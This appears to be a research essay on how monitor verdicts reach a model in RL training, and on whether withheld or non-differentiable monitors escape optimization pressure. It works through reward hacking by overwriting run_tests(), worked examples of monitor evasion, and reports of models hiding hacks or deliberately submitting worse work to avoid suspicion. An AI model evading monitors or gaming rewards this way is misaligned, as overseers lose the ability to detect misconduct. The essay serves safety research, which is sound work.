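# Does keeping a monitor out of the gradient protect it from optimization pressure?

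## The ways a monitor's verdict can reach a model in training

A monitor is a procedure that scores a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misconduct. Companies that build large language models want to use monitors both to detect when a model cheats, deceives or helps someone do harm, and to train the model to stop. The risk is that this training teaches the model to evade the monitor, leaving the developer with a model that still misbehaves and a monitor that no longer detects it. One common proposal is to keep the monitor "out of the gradient". That phrase covers at least two quite different arrangements, and distinguishing them requires some background in machine learning.

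### How training changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. For any prompt, the weights determine the probability of every possible output. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for assigning these probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually guided by a gradient, which lists for each weight how much a chosen score would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly.

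Reinforcement learning is the most important form of training here. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and an update shifts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable. The update uses the gradient of the probability of the text the model wrote. The reward is only a number that sets the direction and size of the update, so the scoring rule doesn't need to be differentiable.

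In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a training environment for a coding model from medium and hard programming problems. An answer earns 3.0 points for passing the unit tests (automatic checks that the code gives the right results) and 0.5 for compiling. The model can earn all 3.5 points either by solving the problem or by writing code that overwrites run_tests(), the function that runs the tests, with a version that passes anything.

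Suppose the policy solves a hard problem one time in five and overwrites the tests one time in a hundred. Honest attempts mostly fail, but overwriting the tests always earns full reward, so whenever a sampled answer does it, the update makes overwriting more likely. Earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. This training is also an example of optimization pressure, which is any process that makes a model more likely to have some property because that property scored well. Here, that property is passing the tests, which the model can do without solving the problem.

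### What a monitor looks at

One kind of monitor, the activation probe, takes a model's internal activations as input. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these lists, using example texts labeled, in the coding case, "overwrites the tests" or "does not". The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of learned coefficients, adds up the products and averages the sums over the whole text. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Google has put probes into its public Gemini models to catch misuse.

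A judge is a language model prompted to score another model's text. In the coding environment, the judge receives a description of the task and a generic description of reward hacking that doesn't mention the run_tests() loophole. It scores the text from 0 to 10 with no other information.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious cases. Such monitors are attractive because models often write their plans down openly. "Let's hack" is one of the phrases Korbak and colleagues cite from real reasoning traces. Wong and colleagues trained their model without a chain of thought, so the running example here becomes a version of the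 coding model that reasons first and writes that redefining run_tests() would be quicker than solving the problem. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a prompted language model too, and in that sense a judge, but it gets separate treatment because developers can reward a model's answers while leaving its reasoning unscored.

A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can tell whether the model misbehaved by reading its chain of thought or actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought can omit much of that reasoning and still reveal that the model overwrote the tests.

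Whatever its input, a monitor typically produces a score, and a developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Recall, the share of misconduct the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, describe how well it works at that threshold. If the coding model overwrites the tests in 100 of 1,000 answers, a monitor with 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 60 of the overwrites and 45 of the 900 honest answers, so more than two in five flags are false.

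A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification catches 56.8% of cases when its threshold lets it flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold lets it flag 1%. For the same reason, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a combined measure that gives a score of 0 to a monitor that flags everything or nothing.

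### From verdict to weights

A monitor affects a model most directly when the gradient passes through the monitor. A probe's score is a smooth function of the activations, which are a smooth function of the weights, so a developer can calculate how the score would change with each weight and use the result in the update. In practice, the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Given a text in which the model overwrote run_tests(), the training code holds the text fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the probe's score on it. This directly changes how the model represents the overwriting. It affects whether the model will overwrite the function again only because the same weights control both. The same method is harder to use with a judge, because a judge receives the model's text as discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.

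A developer can also use the monitor's score in the reward without using its derivatives, which creates black-box pressure. Suppose the coding run subtracts 3.0 points from every flagged answer. An overwrite that the monitor catches now earns 0.5, and one that it misses still earns 3.5. If both appear among the answers to one problem, the update favours the missed one, even though the calculation used no derivative of the monitor. The penalty can be all-or-nothing, as here, or it can grow with the score, which reveals more detail about what the monitor responds to.

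A judge's verdicts can reach the policy indirectly, as labels for training a reward model. A developer might have the judge mark the better of two answers many thousands of times, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those marks, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy's reward still depends on the judge's labels, even though the judge doesn't score the policy during training.

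Probes can supply rewards, penalties and labels, just as judges can. "Non-differentiable" therefore describes how a developer uses a monitor, not whether the monitor has derivatives.

Selection pressure is easier to overlook. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on training against monitors, reprints a fable by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad. Frog puts the chain of thought in a "stop_gradient() box", named after the programming command that treats a quantity as a constant when calculating derivatives, and says there will be no more optimization pressure on it. Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure," and Frog concedes this.

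Selection can act on single samples. Wong and colleagues use the word "screening" for dropping flagged answers from training without penalising them. The overwrites that the monitor caught then do not affect the update, while the ones it missed stay in and earn their 3.5 points. Selection can also act on checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during a run. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability degrades during training. Finally, selection can act on finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* contrasts a penalty in the loss with a test used only at the end of training. If a model fails the test, the developer discards it and trains another by a different method.

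A monitor's verdict can also reach the model through developers' decisions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which tendencies training favours, points out that companies change the training after looking at evaluations, interpretability results or their own impressions of the model. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, counts several such habits as selection, including patching problems the monitor finds and letting its results guide the choice of training methods.

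In the coding run, the monitor might flag a batch of answers that redefine run_tests(). An engineer then makes the function read-only, and the team restarts training from the original weights. The monitor's verdicts were never part of the reward. But suppose the monitor did not recognise another trick, ending the program before the tests run. That trick still earns reward, and the next model trains in an environment from which the team has removed only the hacks the monitor could detect.

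These uses pass on very different amounts of information. Wong and colleagues train on 256 answers per step for 400 steps, so a penalty on every flagged answer uses 102,400 verdicts per run. A release test at the end gives one verdict per model. An engineer reading flags passes on an amount somewhere between these, which is hard to measure because a person can take a general lesson from a few examples.

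Finally, a model can become harder to monitor even when no monitor's verdict reaches training. Schulz describes feedback spillover, in which training on a model's outputs changes its chain of thought. Suppose the team leaves the coding model's reasoning alone but penalises answers whose comments mention cheating. The same weights produce the comments and the reasoning, so a habit the model learns in one can carry over to the other. The model also writes its answer after its reasoning, and a chain of thought that openly plans a cheat makes a comment about cheating more likely, so penalising the comment also discourages the plan. Meanwhile, the model may keep overwriting the tests. Other training choices could have similar side effects. For example, a penalty on long reasoning, which developers have good commercial reasons to impose, might lead the model to skip the steps that a monitor needs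 to see.

Whether a case counts as spillover is not always clear. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* lists implicit training on very similar proxies among the things that can spoil a measure. Suppose a team withholds one judge but rewards the model with another, built on the same language model with a slightly different prompt. The withheld judge's verdicts never reach the model, but training has probably still put pressure on many of that judge's blind spots. Korbak and colleagues raise a related case. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its chain of thought, the reasoning may sway their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings will carry the effect into training even if the reward model is never given the reasoning. The raters are then acting as chain-of-thought monitors, whether or not anyone intended it, and the pressure is black-box.

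### Non-differentiable and withheld

A model can be trained on a monitor's verdicts even when no gradient flows through the monitor. For example, a non-differentiable judge can still affect training by taking 3.0 points off the reward for every flagged answer throughout a run.

A withheld monitor is one whose verdicts developers use in no reward, label, filter or choice between models. Withholding a monitor rules out pressure through the gradient, black-box pressure and selection pressure, leaving only spillover. A team can fail to meet this standard without noticing. For example, engineers who read a monitor's flags every morning and patch the environment accordingly have not withheld it, even if it has never contributed to a reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique* takes the strictest position, treating any use of a chain-of-thought monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or any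 other as pressure on the chain of thought. People disagree about whether developers should ever train on a model's internals, but both sides need to distinguish withheld monitors from the rest to state their disagreement clearly.

Either safeguard is supposed to protect the monitor. The natural, checkable definition of protection is that the monitor's recall on real misconduct stays near its pre-training level at the same false-positive rate. A fall in the number of flags isn't enough to show whether recall has changed. Suppose the coding model overwrote the tests in 100 of 1,000 answers before training and the monitor caught 80 of them, and that after training it catches 20. If the model now overwrites the tests 25 times, recall is still 80% and the training has worked. If it overwrites them 400 times, recall has dropped to 5%. Monitor evasion occurs when the model has learned to respond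 in ways that lower the monitor's accuracy while the misconduct continues.

Telling them apart requires a source of truth other than the monitor. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains a monitor for reward hacking in code, labels its examples with hidden tests and a judge and keeps both out of the monitor's input. The examples of misconduct also have to come from the trained model, because a monitor can keep its old score on a set of overwrites collected before training and still miss most of the model's current misconduct.

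Whether a monitor is protected in this sense is separate from whether the model behaves well. If a model overwrites the tests on every problem and the monitor flags it each time, the monitor is fully intact. Recall is undefined once the model stops overwriting tests altogether, because recall is the share of misconduct the monitor catches and there is no misconduct left.

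## How a model adapts to a monitor that gives it no gradient

A penalty on flagged answers changes the coding model's weights even when the training code never computes a derivative of the monitor, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### The update under a penalty

Fix one prompt, and write y for an answer, π(y) for the probability that the policy gives it, r(y) for its task reward, m(y) for the monitor's score and λ for the size of the penalty. Training tries to raise the average penalised reward:

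J = Σ π(y) · (r(y) − λm(y))

The sum runs over every possible answer. If the monitor reads only text, a small change in the weights leaves r and m for any given answer exactly where they were. Only the probabilities move, so the gradient of J (written ∇J) is

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · (r(y) − λm(y))

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), and the sum becomes an average over answers that the policy writes:

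∇J = average of (r(y) − λm(y)) · ∇log π(y)

This is the policy gradient. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer y more probable. The bracket in front of it sets how far to move them, and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. The monitor only contributes a number to that bracket. The formula never differentiates m, so a human reader or a list of banned words would affect the weights in the same way as a judge.

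Suppose that, of eight sampled answers to a hard problem, six fail honestly and two pass by overwriting run_tests(), and the monitor catches only one of the overwrites. Passing the tests adds 1 to the reward, and a flag subtracts 1. Most algorithms compute each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. With no penalty, both overwrites have an advantage of +0.75. With the penalty, the caught overwrite drops to −0.125, the same as an honest failure, and the missed one rises to +0.875. So the penalty discourages the caught overwrite but, by lowering the group average, slightly strengthens the push towards the missed one.

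The policy gradient does have one real limitation, which is that it can reinforce only the evasions that the policy already produces. If no sampled answer gets past the monitor, the update has no evasion to make more likely. (With enough queries an attacker could estimate the derivatives of m from its scores alone, but reinforcement learning works without them.)

### What backpropagation through a probe adds

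The derivation assumed that m stays put when the weights change. For an activation probe that is false, because its score on a text depends on the weights too. Write the score as m(y, θ), with θ for the weights. The product rule then gives two terms:

∇J = average of (r(y) − λm(y, θ)) · ∇log π(y) − λ · average of ∇m(y, θ), with y held fixed

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients through a network, can compute the extra term at the end. When a developer uses the probe's score only as a reward penalty, the training code treats the score as a constant, so this term is left out. Keeping a probe out of the gradient means dropping this term and keeping the other.

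The deleted term is powerful because it contains the derivative of the monitor's score with respect to the model's activations. For a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, with coefficients w), this derivative is w, so backpropagation pushes the activations in the direction opposite to w. If the model has 4,000 activations per token at the probe's layer, the derivative supplies 4,000 numbers per token on how to lower the score, whereas a penalty supplies one number per answer. The deleted term can also lower the score on an overwrite without changing any of its words. The policy gradient only makes some texts more likely than others, so it has no term that directly lowers the score of an unchanged text.

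Some pressure on the activations still remains after the deletion. At any point in training the weights are fixed, so the text determines the model's activations on it. A probe's score is therefore a function of the text, as a judge's is, and the policy can shift towards texts whose activations happen to score low. For example, the coding model might learn to introduce its overwrite with a comment about setting up a local test harness, if that comment changes the activations enough to lower the score. Every weight update also changes the activations on all texts as a side effect, and experiments with probe penalties have since measured this drift.

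A formula from evolutionary biology separates these effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models by asking how the average score on any trait changes between two training steps. Applied to a monitor's score, it is

change in average score = covariance of ω and m + average of ω · Δm

Here ω is a text's new probability divided by its old one, and Δm is the change in that text's score. George Price published the original version in 1970 to describe how natural selection shifts a population's average between generations. The covariance term, called "selection", is negative when low-scoring texts gain probability. The other term, called "transmission", is zero for a judge because the judge scores only the text, which stays the same, but a probe's score on the same text may change.

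The two ways of using a probe differ most in transmission. Let g be the average of ∇m with the text held fixed. When training backpropagates through the probe, each update includes a term proportional to −λg. This term changes the average score by an amount proportional to −λ|g|², so it never raises the score. A reward penalty adds no such term, so transmission is only a by-product of the rest of the update and can raise the score as easily as lower it.

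An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows what selection can do alone. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school arithmetic problems and tracked 15 internal features at its twelfth layer. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They trained only the layers above the twelfth, so the same text always produced the same feature scores, and transmission was exactly zero. The reward depended only on the final answer. Even so, features that initially correlated with correct answers generally rose, and features with the opposite correlation generally fell. Most of the change happened within about five updates. The covariance predicted the change at each step with a correlation of 0.98.

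So the average reading of a probe can move quickly even when no update touches the layers it reads. The experiment included no penalty on the features, and it can't tell us how far one would push them. But a penalty works through the same covariance, which the developer has now put there on purpose. (As a remedy for unwanted traits, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward. That is the r − λm of the derivation above, and it discourages only what the scoring function measures.)

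A reward penalty should still put some pressure on activations, though less than backpropagation does. The pressure is not weaker when the monitor is a judge that reads only text, because the policy gradient is then already the whole gradient.

### A worked example

The harm from this pressure is easiest to see if the model has only three options. Suppose that before training, the coding model works honestly in 90% of its answers, overwrites the tests in a way the monitor flags in 9%, and overwrites them in a way the monitor misses in 1%. The monitor's recall is then 90%, and for simplicity it never flags honest work. Honest answers pass the tests 40% of the time, so their average reward is 0.4. Both kinds of overwrite always pass, but a flag subtracts 1 from the reward, so flagged overwrites get 0 and unflagged ones get 1.

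Let each behaviour's share grow in proportion to exp(reward × t), where t measures the amount of training, and rescale the shares so that they add up to one. At t = 7.5 the unscaled shares are

honest: 0.90 × exp(3) = 18.08

flagged hack: 0.09 × exp(0) = 0.09

unflagged hack: 0.01 × exp(7.5) = 18.08

Honest work and unflagged hacks are level at just under half of all answers each. Recall is 0.09 divided by 18.17, or about 0.5%.

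Repeating the run with the monitor withheld gives both hacks a reward of 1. The flagged hack grows to 162.7, and the other two numbers don't change. Hacks make up about 91% of behaviour, and recall is still 90%.

| Training (t) | Penalised: answers flagged | Penalised: all hacks | Penalised: recall | Withheld: answers flagged | Withheld: all hacks | Withheld: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
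| 0 | 9% | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 8% | 42% | 30% | 33% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 19% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 90% |
| 7.5 | 0.25% | 50% | 0.5% | 82% | 91% | 90% |

Withholding the monitor preserves the measurement but does not prevent the misconduct. The penalised model hacks less than the other model throughout, and its hacking rate dips below 8% around t = 2 before climbing. A developer who stopped there would have a slightly more honest model, but the monitor's recall would already have fallen from 90% to about 55%. A developer who kept going and watched only the flags would see them fall at every stage while hacking rose from one answer in ten to one in two. In the withheld run, the flags are alarming from early on. This warning helps only if someone is prepared to stop the run and fix the environment, and once they do, the monitor no longer counts as withheld.

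Recall falls as the ratio of missed to caught hacks rises. That ratio starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of exp(λt), regardless of the size of the task reward. At λ = 1 and t = 7.5, the factor is about 1,800, which gives about 200 missed hacks for each one caught.

Making the missed hack ten thousand times rarer at the start only triples the training it needs to draw level with honest work. If it began at one answer in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would draw level at about t = 23. Real training has some protection that the formula lacks, because it reinforces only what the model samples. In a run with about 100,000 answers, the size that Wong and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million behaviour that stayed at its starting rate would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all. The example also holds the pass rate of honest work at 40%. If the model learned to solve nearly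 every problem, the missed hack would have little advantage.

The exponential rule is an idealisation, but it has some support. It solves the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which a behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives "replicator-like dynamics" for reinforcement learning on language models. Its version adds noise from the choice of problems and samples, and each answer's growth also depends on the rewards of other answers, because reinforcing one answer changes the probability of others. The same exponential describes the end point of training with a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty is β per unit of KL divergence, the optimal policy reweights the starting shares by exp(reward/β). The last row of the table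 therefore also describes the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β of about 0.13.

Other toy models change the details, and in one of them recall in the withheld run doesn't stay at 90%. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, analysed a policy in which each behaviour has an adjustable number that helps determine its probability. The update to each number is the behaviour's advantage multiplied by its probability, so the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours becomes likelier still relative to the other. The flagged hack starts nine times as likely as the unflagged one, and recall rises to almost 99% by the time hacks make up 91% of behaviour.

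Chance could instead lower a withheld monitor's recall in a particular run, even with no systematic pressure against the monitor. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended with different dominant behaviours, depending on which ones the policy happened to sample early. The constant 90% is best read as the case with neither effect.

The same simulations are relevant to the penalised run. Geodesic gave a policy the choice between a faithful method that succeeds 80% of the time and a hack that always works. When the hack was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the faithful method first and switched to the hack only with further training. Early honest improvement is therefore weak evidence that a rare, unflagged hack won't become dominant later.

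### Selection by best-of-n

A developer can also use the combined score to choose among finished answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The weights don't change unless the developer then trains on the winners, but the selection immediately shifts the distribution of answers, up to a mathematical limit.

The usual measure of distance here is the KL divergence. It takes the answers that the new policy gives, computes the logarithm of each one's new probability divided by its old probability, and averages the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To find the ceiling, rank all the answers the policy could give from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank u. The best of n falls there with a density of n · uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower.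 Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each further nat requires multiplying n by about e (2.7). The formula gives only an upper bound because answers can tie, and choosing among tied answers adds no information.

Suppose the coding model faces a problem too hard for it to solve honestly, so an unflagged hack scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A single try has a 1% chance of being an unflagged hack, and 16 tries have a 15% chance of including at least one. The monitor's recall among the kept answers falls from 90% to about 34%. Because most tries tie at 0, the policy has moved by only 0.27 nats, far below the ceiling. With 1,000 tries, the kept answer is almost always an unflagged hack.

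A small distance from the starting point therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works. The penalised run in the worked example had moved 1.65 nats when recall reached 0.5%, which is within the ceiling for best-of-16. Filtering out the 9% of answers that the monitor flags moves the distribution by less than 0.1 nats, yet the monitor missed every hack that remains. The ceiling does limit how common a rare behaviour can become, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. Choosing between trained models by a monitor's score is also best-of-n, with a much smaller n.

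The limit rises when a developer trains the model to imitate its selected answers and repeats the process. The best of 16 answers, each already the best of 16, is the best of 256. Three such rounds have the same limit as a single best-of-4,096 selection, about 7.3 nats.

The classic experiment on what happens as a policy moves further is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a true score to compare with an imperfect one, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and checked the result with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β for constants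 fitted to each setting, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β ln d)

With larger proxies, the gold score began to fall later. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL values aren't comparable between the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, as the exponential rule in the worked example also implies.

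A monitor inside the reward corresponds to Gao's proxy, and real misconduct corresponds to the gold score. Gao's proxy and gold scores diverged even though no gradient passed from the proxy to the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found similar deterioration in methods that train a policy directly on preference labels, without an explicit reward model. Turning a monitor's verdicts into labels may therefore not protect them from optimization pressure.

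### What the withheld case depends on

Recall held steady in the withheld run because caught and missed hacks earned the same reward. That equality was an assumption about the task, and withholding a monitor doesn't make it true. Suppose the overwrites that the monitor catches crash one time in five, so they earn 0.8 on average, while the missed ones always pass. Recall then falls to 67% by t = 7.5. A deliberate penalty of 0.2 on flagged answers would have produced the same figure, because the update depends on the difference in reward, whatever its cause.

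A link of this kind could easily arise by accident. If a reward model gives higher scores to tidy, well-commented code, and a withheld monitor tends to miss tidy hacks, training will select for hacks that the monitor misses. The link can also help the monitor, if the conspicuous hacks earn the most reward.

Soubki and colleagues show that such a correlation can strongly reinforce a habit that isn't itself rewarded. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the trained model almost entirely ignored wrong suggestions in tests. When they were right at least half the time, it followed nearly every wrong suggestion after only 100 updates. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time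 is no better than a guess, so the habit developed where it correlated with reward during training. Behavior that a withheld monitor doesn't flag could become more common in the same way if it correlates with reward.

Generalisation can also break the assumption. A model might learn something broader than a particular hack, such as working out what the process that scores it will accept. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts monitors used during deployment as graders, as well as those used in training. A reward-seeking model that believed a monitor was watching might hide its hacks from it, even if that monitor's verdicts had never affected the model's weights.

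*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, suggests why training might produce such a general habit when a separate trick for each environment earns the same reward. It sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts out more effective or if the model gets better at it faster. With many environments, it also matters how well an improvement made in one carries over to the rest. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do, then enough variety in training makes it dominant even when it starts out very rare. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that attempts that reason about reward don't benefit when the model gets better at doing a task directly.

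*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. Such measurements could help test the prediction in *Physics of RL* that varied training environments favour reasoning about reward. Developers have strong reasons to vary their environments, so if that prediction holds, the assumption behind withheld monitors will become less reliable as training broadens.

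The most direct evidence from a large model comes from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that pursues the task itself act alike whenever the grader rewards the task. To distinguish the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one test, one copy was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, and the other on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

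The researchers ran this on checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average influence of the grader's supposed preferences also grew over the run, while the influence of other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Training on reward hacking had a similar effect on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

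After fine-tuning had planted a belief about the grader, these tests measured honesty and coding style, not a withheld monitor's recall. Extending the results to monitor evasion is an inference, but a case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model makes it more plausible. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

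Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and the original model differ in too many ways to say which difference was responsible.

Geodesic's toy model suggests that one factor may be the mix of motives a model has when reinforcement learning begins. In its simulations, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking earned identical reward in training, and whichever started out more common came to dominate. The learning curves were indistinguishable from run to run. The resulting policies behaved differently only on inputs outside the training distribution, where a developer would be relying on the withheld monitor.

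## What hidden gradients did for image classifiers

Researchers in computer vision have extensively tested whether a classifier becomes safer when attackers can't compute its gradient. A monitor is also a classifier, so their results bear directly on the claim that a non-differentiable monitor is protected. But the attackers were people altering pictures, and only some of the results carry over to a model in training.

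### Adversarial examples and gradient masking

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "cat". An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier mislabel it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a well-known case in which an attacker adds a small, calculated disturbance to a picture of a panda, and the classifier labels the result a gibbon with high confidence.

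The gradient makes such disturbances easy to find. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening each pixel would make "gibbon" more or less probable. The simplest attack changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that makes "gibbon" more probable. Stronger attacks take many steps and keep the total change within a set limit, so that the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers measure a classifier's robustness as its accuracy on pictures attacked within that limit.

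Since the attacks used the gradient, an obvious defence was to remove it. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) uses a thought experiment to show why this fails. Suppose a classifier reports only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to a pixel now leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the classifier still mislabels every picture it mislabelled before, so the defender has only made the mistakes harder to find.

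In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had already named this kind of defence "gradient masking" and shown a way around it. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, collected MetaMind's labels for 6,400 images, and trained a substitute network to imitate those labels. The substitute classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier also mislabelled about 79% of the adversarial examples they made using the substitute's gradients. When they started from standard test digits instead of drawn ones, it mislabelled 84%.

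The same method defeated defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its output barely changes near the training images. Attacks that used a substitute's gradients succeeded where attacks that used the defended network's own gradients failed. Papernot and colleagues also extended the method to decision trees, which have no useful derivatives, although the substitutes imitated these less accurately.

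Masking can also arise by accident. Adversarial training is meant to remove a classifier's mistakes by adding adversarial examples, correctly labeled, to its training data. In one test, Papernot and colleagues trained a network this way on small disturbances, then attacked it with larger ones. Only 10% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 39% of attacks built on a substitute model. The training had partly worked by making the network's gradients less useful to attackers.

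### The defences of 2017

In 2017, several groups proposed defences whose gradients attackers couldn't use, some of them deliberately. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) processed each picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or rebuilding it from small patches of clean pictures. They hoped this would remove the attacker's changes, and they credited the strength of their best methods to non-differentiability and randomness. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier but didn't know about the defence.

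Other researchers treated an unusable gradient as evidence that their defenses worked. *PixelDefend* (2017) uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to shift each picture slightly towards a more probable one before classifying it. When the researchers tried to attack the whole system, the gradient shrank to almost nothing over the long chain of computation, and the attack left the pictures unchanged. They gave this as one reason to believe that adversarial examples for the system were hard to find, though they also released their code and invited attacks.

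Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against an attacker with full access to the classifier, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design. They distinguish three types.

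- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. JPEG compression is an example. The attackers ran the real defence forwards and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing derivatives. For a defence that returns nearly the same picture, the approximation can simply be "no change".
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized and padded each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Averaging over many draws recovered a useful direction. The defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible", but it cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.
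- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in very long computations, because the derivative is a product of many factors and can shrink to nothing or grow beyond use. PixelDefend was one such case, and a smooth approximation of the long computation was enough to get past it.

The new attacks overcame six of the seven defences completely, leaving them with accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, which rebuilt pictures with a different generative model, kept 55% accuracy.

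The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, generates new adversarial examples throughout training with a many-step gradient attack. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its designers' claims. So the most successful defence on that dataset left its gradient exposed and used it during training to find and correct mistakes.

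Hiding the gradient could undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. One of the seven defences replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 30% under the new attack. This was well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the network had trained only against attacks that the encoding weakened.

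### True risk and measured risk

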